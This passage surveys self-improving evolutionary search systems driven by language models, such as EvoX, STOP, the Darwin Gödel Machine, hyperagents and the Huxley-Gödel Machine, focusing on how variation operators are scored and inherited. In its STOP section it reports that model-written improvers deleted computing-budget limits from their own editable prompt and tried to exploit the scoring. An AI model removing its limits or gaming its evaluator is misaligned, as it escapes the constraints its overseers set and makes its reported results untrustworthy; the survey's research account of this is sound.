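1. EvoX runs the current strategy for a window of W steps, producing and scoring one program at each step. In the experiments W was 10% of the budget, so a run of 100 steps used windows of 10.
2. It subtracts the best score at the start of the window from the best score at the end, giving Δ = s_end − s_start. It also gives the strategy a performance score based on this gain and stores it in a strategy database, with a summary of the population at the time.
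3. If Δ is at least as large as a threshold τ, the strategy stays in place for another window. If Δ is smaller, EvoX treats the search as stagnant.
4. When the search has stagnated, EvoX picks a successful earlier strategy as a parent, adds some others as inspirations and asks GPT-5 to write a new one.
5. EvoX validates the new code. If the check fails, the model tries again, up to a fixed number of times. If every attempt fails, the old strategy continues.
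6. A valid strategy takes over at once. The population of programs carries on unchanged.

The request in step 4 describes the problem and the current population, including the spread of scores, the best few results, the number of steps since the last real improvement and how often the search has reused each parent. These details matter because the value of a strategy depends on the state of the search. Further refinement is unlikely to help if the best programs are all alike, but it may be the right strategy if the population is full of half-finished ideas.

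Validation protects the run against broken code, but a strategy's quality can be judged only from its results in the following window. A mediocre strategy that makes steady small gains passes the stagnation test and stays in place, even if another would have done better. EvoX never runs two strategies side by side from the same population, so it can't compare them directly.

One test problem that illustrates the two loops was to write a program that cleans up a noisy signal arriving over time. A single combined score rewarded staying close to the true signal, giving a smooth output, reacting quickly and not reporting trend changes that never happened. These aims conflict, because heavy smoothing removes noise but also delays the response.

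The run began with a score of 0.499 and a strategy that chose parents and examples at random, which mostly produced simple moving averages. At step 20, EvoX detected that progress had stalled and switched to a greedy strategy that focused on the best program so far. This helped little, because the best program was also a moving average and small edits could not turn it into anything else.

At step 40 the model wrote a more elaborate strategy that drew programs from different score levels and from separate rankings for each of the four aims. A smooth but slow parent, for example, would appear in the request beside a program that reacted quickly. Around step 48 the search found a program that combined an established technique for splitting a signal into components with another for smoothing it, and the score rose by 0.119.

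Progress slowed again, and the population summary showed that many recent programs had similar scores. At step 60, EvoX switched to a strategy that favored rarely used parents and called for structural variation. The programs began to use more advanced filters, including some that run over the data forwards and backwards, and the score rose by 0.056 at about step 70. By step 90, large changes were doing more harm than good, so EvoX switched to local refinement and gained another 0.022 at about step 96.

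The final score was 0.743, 34.1% higher than the score of a run that kept the random strategy throughout. The three jumps add up to 0.197, about four-fifths of the total improvement.

It is harder to say which part of each new strategy mattered. Liu and colleagues attribute the largest jump to mixing programs with complementary strengths. Their record of the run shows that the same strategy also switched from free-form to structural variation, so the change of operator may explain part of the jump. Other problems follow a different pattern. In their circle-packing run, the score rose from 0.364 to 1.0004, and the initial random strategy produced 0.59 points of that gain before any rewriting. Later strategies added the last few hundredths, as the search moved from hand-made placement rules to adjusting all the circles together with a numerical optimizer.

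### Programs that contain their own modifier

EvoX can replace its strategy, but a fixed request still tells the model how to write strategies. In the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, the program that makes improvements can also be the program that it improves. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, call such a program an improver. It takes a scoring function u, a solution s and a language model L, and returns a solution that should be better:

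s′ = I(u, s, L)

The solution is normally a program for some task. But an improver is a program too, so it can receive its own source code as the solution. STOP begins with a simple improver I₀, which asks the model for several improved versions of a solution, scores them and returns the best. It then repeats the following step for a set number of rounds:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

The current improver uses the language model to rewrite its own code, and the result becomes the next improver. The meta-utility û scores an improver by how well it improves solutions to a set of practice tasks.

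In the first round, I₀ sends its own code to the model and gets back, say, four rewritten improvers. It tries each of them on the practice tasks and returns the one whose solutions score best, which becomes I₁. If I₁ keeps a shortlist of good candidates where I₀ kept only one, the second round will use a shortlist to search for I₂. The improver's code contains the prompt it sends to the model, so the model can rewrite the instructions and the search procedure together.

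When Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP with GPT-4, it produced improvers based on several well-known methods, including genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early on to escape dead ends. One improver kept the three best solutions, alternated between safer and more adventurous requests, and counted the improvements from each. It stopped after three rounds without progress. Zelikman and colleagues do not call STOP full recursive self-improvement because the language model and the practice tasks stayed the same.

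During design, the researchers first put the limits on computing budget in the improver's own request text, which the model could edit. In later rounds the model removed these limits, and some improvers tried to exploit the scoring. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function. The improver receives this description from outside, so the model could no longer delete the limits, though it could still ignore them.

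STOP keeps improvers that do well on the practice tasks, on the assumption that they will also be good at improving themselves. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that an improver can have one skill without the other, and give this as one reason why a run may not improve in every round.

The Darwin Gödel Machine makes a similar assumption. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this 2025 system and builds on it. The system is named after Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving the change beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. It starts with one coding agent, a language model together with the code and tools that let it work on software. The agent edits its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks and adds the successful ones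 to an archive. Older versions can become parents again at any time, whereas STOP carries forward only its latest improver.

Before each modification, a separate, hand-written procedure examines the agent's code and past test results and writes an instruction for what to improve. The agent then carries out the instruction. Over many generations, the agent may become much better at editing software, but the procedure stays the same because the agent cannot modify it.

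The system can still get better at improving itself because the test and the self-modification both require programming skill, so an agent that solves more programming tasks will probably also make better edits to its own code. Zhang and colleagues point out that this link does not hold in other fields. If the test were writing poetry, a better poet would not necessarily be better at modifying software. The hand-written procedure was also designed for programming, and they had to adapt it by hand to give the older system a fair chance in other fields.

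These limits lead to a general argument for merging the levels. Suppose that agent A solves tasks and a fixed agent B modifies A. A can never become anything that B cannot think of or carry out. The designer can add an agent C that modifies B, but then C is fixed and its limits pass down to B and A. Adding more levels doesn't solve the problem, because there is never an agent above the top one to modify it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the only way to avoid both an endless stack and a fixed top is to let the modifier modify itself.

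Edmonds had already described this choice for genetic programming, and Tao and colleagues' criticism of Promptbreeder is a particular case of it. The argument is logically sound, but it does not show that fixing the top-level instruction limits the system much. That instruction can be so general that it rules out almost nothing, and what the system achieves then depends on the language model and the information it receives. GEPA does well with a single fixed request. Zhang and colleagues reply with experiments in which a version with a frozen modifier made little progress.

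A hyperagent is a single Python program with two parts, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that can edit the entire program, including its own code. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the initial agents very simple. The first task agent makes one call to a language model and returns the reply. The first meta agent has a command line, a file editor, the results of earlier versions and a count of the remaining steps, and its only instruction is to modify any part of the code.

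At each step the system selects a parent from the archive, and the parent's meta agent produces a modified copy of the whole program. The system tests the copy's task agent and, if the copy works, adds it to the archive. If the system later selects that copy as a parent, the copy's own meta agent does the editing.

This order of events affects selection. In Promptbreeder and CodeEvolve, a new instruction produces a candidate in the same step, so the next score reflects the instruction's quality. A newly edited meta agent has produced nothing when its program is first scored. That score depends on the task agent, which the parent's meta agent wrote. The new meta agent's quality affects scores only in the next generation, and only if the system picks its program as a parent.

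The selection rule takes some account of this by looking beyond the program's own score. It first passes each score α through a curve that favours programs above a moving midpoint, and then divides by 1 plus the number n of working children that the program already has:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − α_mid))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The midpoint α_mid is the average of the three best scores. For example, three programs with scores of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 give a midpoint of 0.55. If the best has five children and the worst has none, their weights are about 0.10 and 0.38, so the weaker program is more than three times as likely to become a parent. This gives untried meta agents a chance to be tested, but it also makes a program's chance of selection depend on its number of children as well as its score.

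The most interesting changes were to the information that the meta agents used. In one run, they wrote a tool that recorded every generation's score and compared the average of the last five with that of the five before. They also built a memory in which each generation left notes for later ones. One task was to predict which research papers a conference had accepted. A meta agent noted that generation 55 was the most accurate, at 63%, but predicted acceptance for only a quarter of the papers, while generation 64 was slightly less accurate but better balanced. The agent proposed combining the two. According to a later note, an attempted correction had gone too far, predicting acceptance for 94% of papers and lowering accuracy to 52%. The next note contained stricter grounds for rejection.

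EvoX has a built-in strategy database and population summary, which do roughly the same job as the hyperagents' notes and score tracker. The hyperagents, by contrast, started with access to the raw results and wrote their own code to organize them. After that, every later modification drew on different evidence, even where the wording of the instruction had not changed. A system can therefore alter its variation operator substantially by changing what the model reads before it writes a modification.

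Merging the two agents removes the fixed modifier, but the language model's weights, the tasks and the evaluator stay fixed. So does the rule for selecting parents in the main experiments, although Zhang and colleagues tried an editable version in a preliminary test. They kept these parts fixed for stability and safety, and to isolate the effect of self-modification. The regress argument also applies to these parts. People still decide what counts as an improvement, even though a hyperagent can rewrite how it searches for one.

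| System | What the search rewrites | Where the system keeps it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (2025 paper) | Instructions and context for the model | A database separate from the programs | The evaluator and the rest of the search procedure |
| AlphaEvolve cloud service (2026) | Core instructions, by a method Google does not describe | Inside the service, out of users' reach | The user's evaluator, problem description and background material |
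| CodeEvolve | Prompts for writing programs | A prompt population on each island, with a link from each program to its prompt | The evaluator, the auxiliary model's instructions and the rule for when to explore |
| EvoPH | The prompt that guides new heuristics | A working prompt that the model revises from the record of results | The evaluator, the rewriting instruction and five kinds of change |
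| EvoX | Code that chooses parents, operators and inspirations | A database of strategies with their results | The evaluator, the operator texts after the start, the stagnation test and the request for new strategies |
| STOP | The improver's code, including its request to the model | The current improver, which the next one replaces | The language model, the practice tasks and the scoring function |
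| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | An archive of agents | The language model, the tests, parent selection and the step that writes improvement instructions |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Together in one program, in an archive of such programs | The language model, the tasks, the evaluator and, in the main experiments, parent selection |

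## How an evolving operator is scored and inherited

An evaluator can score a program or a set of answers directly, but a mutation-prompt or a search strategy produces nothing to score until the system uses it. Each system therefore needs a rule for operator credit, the score it uses to decide whether to keep, copy or drop a variation operator. These rules all use the scores of solutions, but systems differ in which solutions they count. They may count the solutions stored beside the operator, the ones it has just produced, the ones it produces in a separate trial, or everything that descends from it.

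### Riding along with a good solution

Promptbreeder has the simplest rule. A mutation-prompt survives if the task-prompts in its unit win tournaments, even if it was not used to generate them.

Fernando and colleagues recorded how often the operators succeeded, but they used these rates only to analyse the run afterwards, not to decide which mutation-prompts survived. On GSM8K, the best mutation-prompt produced a better task-prompt in 24% of its uses, and others on their list of the most successful did so in 16%, 10% and 3%. Direct mutation as a whole succeeded 12% of the time.

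Suppose that unit A has a true accuracy of 84% and a mutation-prompt that improves a task-prompt 12% of the time. Unit B has a true accuracy of 80% and a mutation-prompt that does so 24% of the time. They meet in a tournament, and each answers its own 100 random questions. On average A scores 0.04 higher, but both scores vary by chance. The standard deviation of the difference between them is

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 100) ≈ 0.054

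A's average lead is therefore 0.04 / 0.054 ≈ 0.74 standard deviations. Under a normal curve, A wins about 77% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. When A wins, the system overwrites B with a copy of A, which has the worse mutation-prompt.

Scoring on more questions would make this worse. With 1,000 questions each, A would win about 99% of the time, because the tournament would measure accuracy more precisely but still wouldn't score the mutation-prompts.

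B's mutation-prompt can make up the difference only through B's descendants, and it gets few chances because only two of the nine equally likely operators apply an inherited mutation-prompt unchanged. An advantage of 12 percentage points in two-ninths of reproductions yields about one extra improved child per 37 reproductions. A unit enters one tournament per generation and a run lasts 20 to 40 generations, so a single line of descent would gain about one extra improvement at most. Biologists call this kind of free ride hitchhiking, and it also happens to genes that raise the mutation rate in bacteria.

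### Prompts that drift into nonsense

Selection becomes weaker still when the task-prompts have little effect on the score. This happened in Promptbreeder's few-shot runs, where each unit also includes worked examples. Fernando and colleagues found that the examples largely determined fitness and that the task-prompts often drifted into nonsense.

On AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, one unit had the task-prompts "The mutant" and "mutant" after 1,600 mutations. The word probably came from the label INSTRUCTION MUTANT, which the system places at the end of its requests. The worked examples contained a lot of junk, including an advertisement for reading worksheets and the controls of a video game in which a mutant chases the player. They also contained correct arithmetic, such as 7 − 4 = 3 unbroken seashells, which apparently gave the model enough to imitate. The best few-shot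 unit scored 87.1% on the test questions, almost the same as the 87.8% Promptbreeder scored without examples.

A tournament on 100 questions only weakly favors the better of two units with similar accuracy. If a clear task-prompt raises a unit's true accuracy from 84% to 85%, that unit beats one without it only about 58% of the time. If clarity adds nothing to accuracy, either unit is equally likely to win, and each rewrite can move the text further from its original meaning without penalty. This may have happened in the AddSub run without examples, where the first task-prompt was sensible but the second, which only had to extract the final answer from the working, was "You know what's cool? A million dollars."

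Drift isn't inevitable. On AQuA-RAT, the multiple-choice algebra set, a few-shot unit still had readable and relevant task-prompts after 1,400 mutations.

The mutation-prompts should be even more prone to drift, though Fernando and colleagues do not report what happened to them in these runs. A mutation-prompt affects its unit's fitness only through task-prompts. When the task-prompts hardly matter, a mutation-prompt that writes nonsense barely lowers that fitness, so selection does little to remove it.

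### Progress over a window

CodeEvolve's rule, which credits a prompt with the best score among its programs, favours prompts that happened to receive excellent parents, because even a slightly damaged copy of an excellent program scores well. EvoX counts only improvement. After a search strategy has run for a window of W steps, Liu and colleagues give it the score

J = Δ · log(1 + s_start) / √W

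Here s_start is the best score in the population at the start of the window, and Δ is the rise in the best score by the window's end. If the best score goes from 0.50 to 0.62 in ten steps, then, with natural logarithms, J = 0.12 × 0.405 / 3.162 ≈ 0.015.

The logarithm gives more weight to gains from a high starting score, because such gains are usually harder to make. But when the starting score is 0, the formula contains log(1) = 0, so J is zero for any gain, even if a strategy raises the best score from 0 to 0.5.

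One of EvoX's test problems is to place points so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible, with a score of 1 for the best known arrangement. In one run, the first strategy raised the score from 0 to 0.853 in 26 steps, but the formula gives it no credit when applied to that whole stretch. A later strategy that added 0.021 near the top of the scale gets about 0.0045. With windows of ten steps, the first strategy could get some credit in its second and third windows, but still none for its gains in the first.

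The damage is limited because J affects which old strategies EvoX builds on, not whether it keeps using the current one. A strategy with no credit can run as long as it keeps working, but it is unlikely to become a parent afterward.

The formula also depends on the units of the score. Suppose that over ten steps one strategy raises the best score from 0.10 to 0.40 and another raises it from 0.80 to 0.86. The formula gives them about 0.009 and 0.011, so the second ranks higher. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the formula gives them about 22.7 and 8.3, and the first ranks higher. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the solutions, but it changes which strategies EvoX is more likely to build on. Negative scores can also make the formula unusable. In the earlier bin-packing example, the starting score was −3, and log(1 − 3) is undefined, so a designer would have to shift such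 scores first.

A strategy's score also depends on when it is used. In the signal-processing run described earlier, the greedy strategy gained only about 0.01 while the best programs were still moving averages. A similar strategy gained about 0.03 near the end of the run, though it also called for smaller edits. J therefore reflects both the strategy and the population it was given. EvoX partly corrects for this by favouring some strategies that did well in similar conditions when it picks additional ones to show the model.

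J does not count benefits that arrive after the window closes. In the circle-packing run, two strategies that drew parents from neglected programs and from several score levels raised the score by 0.04 and 0.004. Liu and colleagues argue that the variety these strategies preserved was critical to a later discovery, when the search found programs that adjust all the circles together. J gives the earlier strategies no credit for that discovery, and it gives little to the strategy in use at the time, which raised the score by only 0.003. Their account is an interpretation of a single run, and the score was already so close to its final value that no later strategy could have gained much. But any rule that stops counting after W steps will undervalue strategies that prepare for later gains.

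### Trying the operator out

A more direct way to judge an operator is to give it some work and measure the result, which is what STOP does with its improvers. Zelikman and colleagues define the meta-utility of an improver I as

û(I) = (1/n) · Σ u(I(u, s, L))

The sum runs over n practice tasks, each with its own scoring function u and starting solution s, so û is the average score of the solutions the improver returns using the language model L. Every improver starts from the same solutions, so none can score higher by inheriting a better one.

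In the main experiment, the practice task was to find the hidden rule that labels strings of ten bits. The label depends on whether a secret subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones, and some labels are wrong. A solution is a program that predicts labels for new strings, and u is its average accuracy on 20 such puzzles. Since the model's replies vary, the researchers used five identical copies of the task. If an improver's five attempts scored 0.60, 0.75, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.70, its meta-utility would be their average, 0.70. With GPT-4, the average on 50 new puzzles rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement.

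This kind of credit seems to reflect some general skill. Zelikman and colleagues applied one of the better improvers from this experiment to five other tasks without further changes. It beat the original improver on all five, although the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that satisfy a logical formula, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

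The main drawback is that scoring an improver takes a lot of computation. If an improver makes ten model calls per task, scoring it once on five copies of the task takes 50 calls. Comparing four such improvers takes 200 calls, not counting the time to run the programs they write. Zelikman and colleagues note that STOP's resource use grows much faster than that of the improver it produces, and that slow or resource-intensive scoring functions make this worse.

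Even a direct trial can favour a bad operator if the trial differs from the operator's later work. STOP tests improvers on short solutions and then uses them on their own, longer code. With the weaker model GPT-3.5, some improvers randomly replaced strings in a small proportion of lines, which did little harm to a short solution but damaged the improver itself. In other runs, most proposed changes made solutions worse, so an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged could score best. Progress stopped once such an improver was selected. Only 12% of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs produced an improvement of at least 3%.

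Zhang and colleagues use a longer trial to measure the meta agent inside a hyperagent. They freeze the meta agent and let it produce up to k new task agents from a given starting agent. They then choose the best one on validation tasks and record how much it outperforms the starting agent on test tasks. With k = 50, the trial covers many successive changes, whereas STOP covers one use of the improver. The result still depends on the starting agent. For grading mathematical solutions, the first task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so a meta agent could achieve a large gain partly by fixing the format. The trial also takes too much computation for routine selection, with 50 modifications in each of five repeated runs, and Zhang and colleagues used it only for analysis.

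### Credit through descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents by their own test scores and their number of children. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) bases this on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at modifying itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) and found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how well its descendants would do.

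Their system gives credit to an agent's whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The quantity they would ideally like to know is the expected score of the best agent that the search will eventually find in the clade. They call this clade-metaproductivity. Nobody can observe it during the run, so they estimate it from the tests so far:

estimate = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

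Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 3 of 10 each. A's clade has passed 12 of 30, or 40%. Agent B passes 4 of 10, but its two children pass 6 and 8, so its clade has passed 18 of 30, or 60%. B therefore ranks higher under the clade rule, even though A ranks higher on the agents' own scores.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine then uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near the pass rate of its clade, and the agent with the highest draw produces the next child. The distribution is wide when there have been few tests, so a new agent can still be chosen. The draws become less random as the budget runs out.

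At other steps, the system gives an existing agent another test, usually one that has done well so far. Strong descendants therefore take more tests and count for more in the clade's average. This brings the estimate closer to the best descendant's quality, but it is still an average of past results, while clade-metaproductivity concerns the best result still to come.

To check the estimates, Wang and colleagues measured how well each method's guide to choosing parents correlated with the best score among an agent's descendants in finished runs. They compared their system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent), which always modifies the best agent so far. The tasks were 60 software-engineering problems from SWE-bench Verified and programming exercises from the Polyglot benchmark. In the weighted figures, estimates based on more tests count for more.

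| Method | Guide to choosing parents | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Clade's pass rate | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Squaring the correlations for an agent's own score shows that it accounts for only about 7% to 20% of the variation in the best descendant's score. When calculating the clade's pass rate, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch that contained its best descendant, so that the rate wouldn't gain an unfair advantage by including the result it was supposed to predict.

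An agent's own score is a weak guide partly because of how the comparison was set up. The first agent in a run is usually one of the weakest, but every later agent descends from it, including the best one. Early agents therefore have low scores and excellent descendants, which lowers the correlation even if better agents tend to produce better children. Each method was also tested on the agents from its own run, so the rows do not compare different guides on the same agents. The figures are good evidence that an agent's own score is a weak guide to its best descendant, but they are less useful for judging how much better the clade rule is, especially because the unweighted SWE-bench figures are fairly close.

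The effect on the final result was modest. All three methods started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench problems, and each could run up to 800 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two problems. SICA reached 50.0%, but ran into repeated errors before using its full budget. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 27.1%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, but it runs its tests and modifications in parallel, so the time saved is weak evidence of how well its rule for credit works.

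Lai and colleagues have since taken up the idea. Their system, described in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), also pools results across clades and selects agents by Thompson sampling. The paper cites a score of 78.3% on the same 60 problems from another system, which used a different language model.

Scoring an operator by its descendants can misplace credit. Each descendant's modifier is itself a changed program, so a great-grandchild's strength may come more from its parent than from the distant ancestor. Zhang and colleagues also used descendants' gains to choose which hyperagents to transfer to a new field, but they discounted gains that came many generations later. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gives tests of descendants equal weight at any depth.

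The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates two decisions that Promptbreeder bases on the same score. It uses the clade's record to decide which agent reproduces, and the agent's own record to decide which agent to return to the user. An agent can therefore have many descendants without being a good answer itself. The evaluator and the designer's stated goal are still the same as in the older systems.

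### What better credit costs

| Rule | Delay | Main source of noise | Extra cost | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riding along (Promptbreeder) | None, because the unit already has a score | Everything else in the unit that affects accuracy | None | It looks only at solutions that already exist |
| Progress over a window (EvoX) | W steps | The state of the population and luck within the window | Almost none, because the search continues during the window | To the end of the window |
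| Direct trial (STOP) | One full trial before adoption | Random variation in the model's replies, which repeated trials reduce | High | One use of the improver |
| Descendants (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | Until the agent has tested descendants | Later modifiers' share in the results | Little, because it reuses existing tests | As far as the lineage extends |

The number of answers needed for a direct trial explains why a system like Promptbreeder might use a weaker rule. Of the two mutation-prompts discussed earlier, one improves a task-prompt 12% of the time and the other 24%. Ranking them correctly with 95% reliability would take about 54 children from each. At 100 questions per child, that means 5,400 answers per mutation-prompt. Testing one mutation-prompt for each of the 50 units this way would take 270,000 answers, while a whole Promptbreeder run uses 100,000 to 200,000.

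Counting successes during the run would take less computation, but the count would be hard to interpret. If a task-prompt has a true accuracy of 80%, an exact copy scored on a new batch of questions would beat it about 46% of the time by luck. In the GSM8K run, zero-order hyper-mutation, which writes a fresh mutation-prompt and applies it at once, had the highest success rate of any operator, 42%. An operator that changed nothing would do about as well. The count also ignores the size of each gain, and it favours operators that happen to work on poor task-prompts, which are easier to improve.

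Clade credit needs no separate trials because it counts each test result for both the agent that took the test and all of its ancestors. But a new agent has no descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine must at first judge it by its own score, the same weak guide the older systems use. It can correct an early mistake only if it lets the agent produce descendants.

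## What selection favours when operators are inherited

The Huxley-Gödel Machine counts descendants because its designers wrote that rule into it. Evolutionary theory suggests that a search may come to favour operators with good descendants even without such a rule, if children inherit the operator. The argument starts from an equation George Price published in 1970.

### The Price equation

The equation splits the change in a population's average into two parts. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives its usual form:

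w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

Here z is any measurable property of a candidate, such as accuracy, and w is proportional to the number of descendants it leaves. A bar marks an average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in average z from one generation to the next. The Δz in the last bracket is the average difference in z between a candidate and its descendants.

The first term is the covariance between number of descendants and accuracy, and it measures the change due to selection. It is positive when more accurate candidates leave more descendants. The second term is the average change in accuracy from parent to child, weighted by each parent's number of descendants. Biologists often call it the transmission term, and it covers every source of change other than selection, including mutation.

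Suppose a population has eight prompts, four with an accuracy of 80% and four with 60%. The better four leave six children and the others leave two. If the children were exact copies, the average would rise from 70% to 75%, so the selection term is +5. But if each rewrite lowers accuracy by 6 points, the transmission term is −6 and the average falls to 69%, even though the better prompts left more children. Frank (2011) notes in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that improvement by selection and decay in transmission often oppose each other in this way.

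The w in the equation is a type's actual contribution to the next generation, not the designer's score. Biologists call this contribution "fitness", but Altenberg (1995) points out in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* that the word changed meaning when computer scientists adopted it. In evolutionary computation, it came to mean the function that the designer wrote down. These two meanings correspond to the effective and the nominal objective, respectively.

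The equation is an identity, so it holds for every population and predicts nothing without further assumptions. Frank quotes critics who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank agrees that it is a tautology, in the sense of a formal equivalence, but thinks it helps to separate causes. Here it can show where an inherited operator might make a difference, but not how large the difference would be.

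### How selection reaches the transmission term

With a fixed operator, every prompt in the example goes through the same kind of rewrite and loses 6 points on average. Now suppose each prompt carries its own mutation-prompt. Half of the better prompts and half of the worse ones carry a careful instruction, which loses 2 points per rewrite. The others carry a careless one, which loses 10. The average loss is still 6 points.

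In the first generation, the two instructions spread equally well because they accompany equally accurate prompts, so each passes to four children. The children with the careful instruction score 78, 78, 78 and 58, while those with the careless one score 70, 70, 70 and 50. If the top half of the population again produces six of the next eight children, on average five of the eight will carry the careful instruction. The average accuracy lost in a rewrite then falls from 6 points to 5.

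The Price equation also applies to this cost, since z can be any property. The covariance between the cost of rewriting and the number of descendants was zero in the first generation, but in the second, units with lower rewriting costs had more descendants. The system never scored the instructions themselves, but they came under selection because they affected the scores of the prompts they were inherited with.

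This works only if the instructions differ in their effects and stay with a lineage long enough for the difference to show. AlphaEvolve stores its meta-prompts in a separate database, so they don't stay with a lineage, and the outcome depends on whatever credit the designers assign to operators. Promptbreeder does keep instructions with their lineages, but the effect is weak because only two of its nine operators apply an inherited mutation-prompt unchanged. The 8-point gap between careful and careless instructions would therefore shrink to about 1.8 points when averaged over all reproductions.

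### Effective fitness

This kind of selection also occurs in a search with a fixed operator, because candidates differ in how well they withstand mutation. In *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, Nordin and Banzhaf studied it in programs that evolve by crossover, which swaps blocks of code between two programs. The most common result of a swap was a much worse program. The second most common was no change, because evolved programs contain a lot of code that does nothing, such as a branch that runs only if 2 is less than 1, and a swap inside that code does no harm.

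They estimated the share P′ of the next generation that a program will hold, given its present share P:

P′ ≈ P · (f / f̄) · (1 − p_c · (C_e / C_a) · p_d)

Here f is the program's score, f̄ is the population's average score, and p_c is the chance that the program undergoes crossover. C_e / C_a is the share of the program's code that is active, and p_d is the chance that a swap in active code makes the program worse. Nordin and Banzhaf call f multiplied by the last bracket the program's effective fitness.

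Suppose p_c is 0.7 and p_d is 0.8. A program that scores 1.0 and consists entirely of active code has an effective fitness of 1.0 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.44. A program that scores 0.8 but is half padding has an effective fitness of 0.8 × (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.58. The lower-scoring program takes a larger share of the next generation because it is harder to damage.

Nordin and Banzhaf regard this as undesirable in most cases, but the same pressure can also help. A program can lower its risk of crossover damage by doing the same job with less active code. In their example, a program must return 0, 1, 4 and 9 for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. One solution lists the four answers and another computes x × x. Both have perfect scores, but the second has less code for crossover to damage, and it also works for inputs outside the test. The effective objective differs from the nominal one here, but most designers would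 welcome the difference.

The nonsense task-prompts in Promptbreeder's few-shot runs may be a similar case, because good worked examples protected a unit's score from bad rewrites.

In *"Effective" Fitness Landscapes for Evolutionary Systems*, Stephens describes a second way in which a type can become common without scoring well. One of his examples uses two-digit strings, where 00 and 01 both score 1, 10 scores 0.1 and 11 scores 10. From a random start, 01 becomes more common than 00 because the successful 11 can turn into 01 with a single change but needs two to become 00. This can even move the population towards a slightly lower score. In a language-model search, proposal bias could likewise make certain outputs common even if they don't reproduce well themselves.

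*Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks* concludes that, in general, among equally fit types, effective fitness is higher for those more likely to have fit descendants. It also notes that effective fitness can reasonably be defined in more than one way.

All these effects occur with fixed operators, so the nominal and effective objectives already differ before operators are inherited. Inheriting the operator adds another trait that affects how a candidate's children turn out. This trait can change more freely than padding in a program, because a new mutation-prompt doesn't change the current score of the candidate carrying it.

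### Altenberg's argument for evolvability

A robust program keeps its score when mutated but does not necessarily improve. Altenberg (1994), in *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming*, argued that selection could also favour evolvability, which he defined as a population's ability to produce variants fitter than any so far.

His argument concerns the blocks of code that genetic programming copies from one program into another. Some blocks are more likely than others to improve the program that receives them. When a block improves a program, that program leaves more descendants, which also carry the block. Because more programs then contain the block, the system copies it into others more often.

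A routine that squares a number might be useful in many programs, but a constant tuned to one formula is probably useless anywhere else. Even so, the programs that contain the constant may score higher than those that contain the routine. Altenberg therefore separates a block of code's "constructional fitness", which reflects the effect of adding it to programs, from the average score of the programs that already contain it.

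He also expected the balance to shift during a run, perhaps from innovative code to conservative code as the population matures. This is probably because almost any addition can help a poor program but most additions damage a good one, so harmless blocks do best in the end.

A mutation-prompt resembles one of these blocks because it is inherited along with solutions and influences later ones, though it affects the score less directly.

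Altenberg's later paper adds that a search can beat random sampling only if parents with more descendants are also more likely to have very good children. His example is a problem in which one candidate scores highly and all the others score equally poorly. Once the search finds the good candidate, selection multiplies it, but its altered children are no better than random guesses. On such a problem, the scores contain no hints that a mutation-prompt could exploit. Altenberg describes the operator's power as "knowledge" of the fitness function. In a language-model search, much of that knowledge is in the model's weights before the run begins, which probably leaves less for an evolved instruction to add.

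Altenberg's *Emergent Phenomena in Genetic Programming*, also from 1994, classifies systems by which features emerge and which the designer specifies. In a genetic algorithm with inherited modifiers of variation, the genetics partly emerges, but the designer still specifies selection. Promptbreeder fits this description well.

### Evolution as learning to learn

In *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, Frans and Witkowski (2021) argue more broadly that evolution in a population can do meta-learning in a single loop. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means training a system so that it will perform well after some further training. It usually needs a complete inner training run for every step of an outer one.

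The argument is that a gene must help both its present carrier and the later carriers that inherit it if it is to last. In the paper's example, a type called Red scores higher than a type called Blue, but one of Red's genes kills half of its offspring, so Blue's descendants gradually become more common. Several lineages must survive each generation, or Blue will disappear before its advantage shows.

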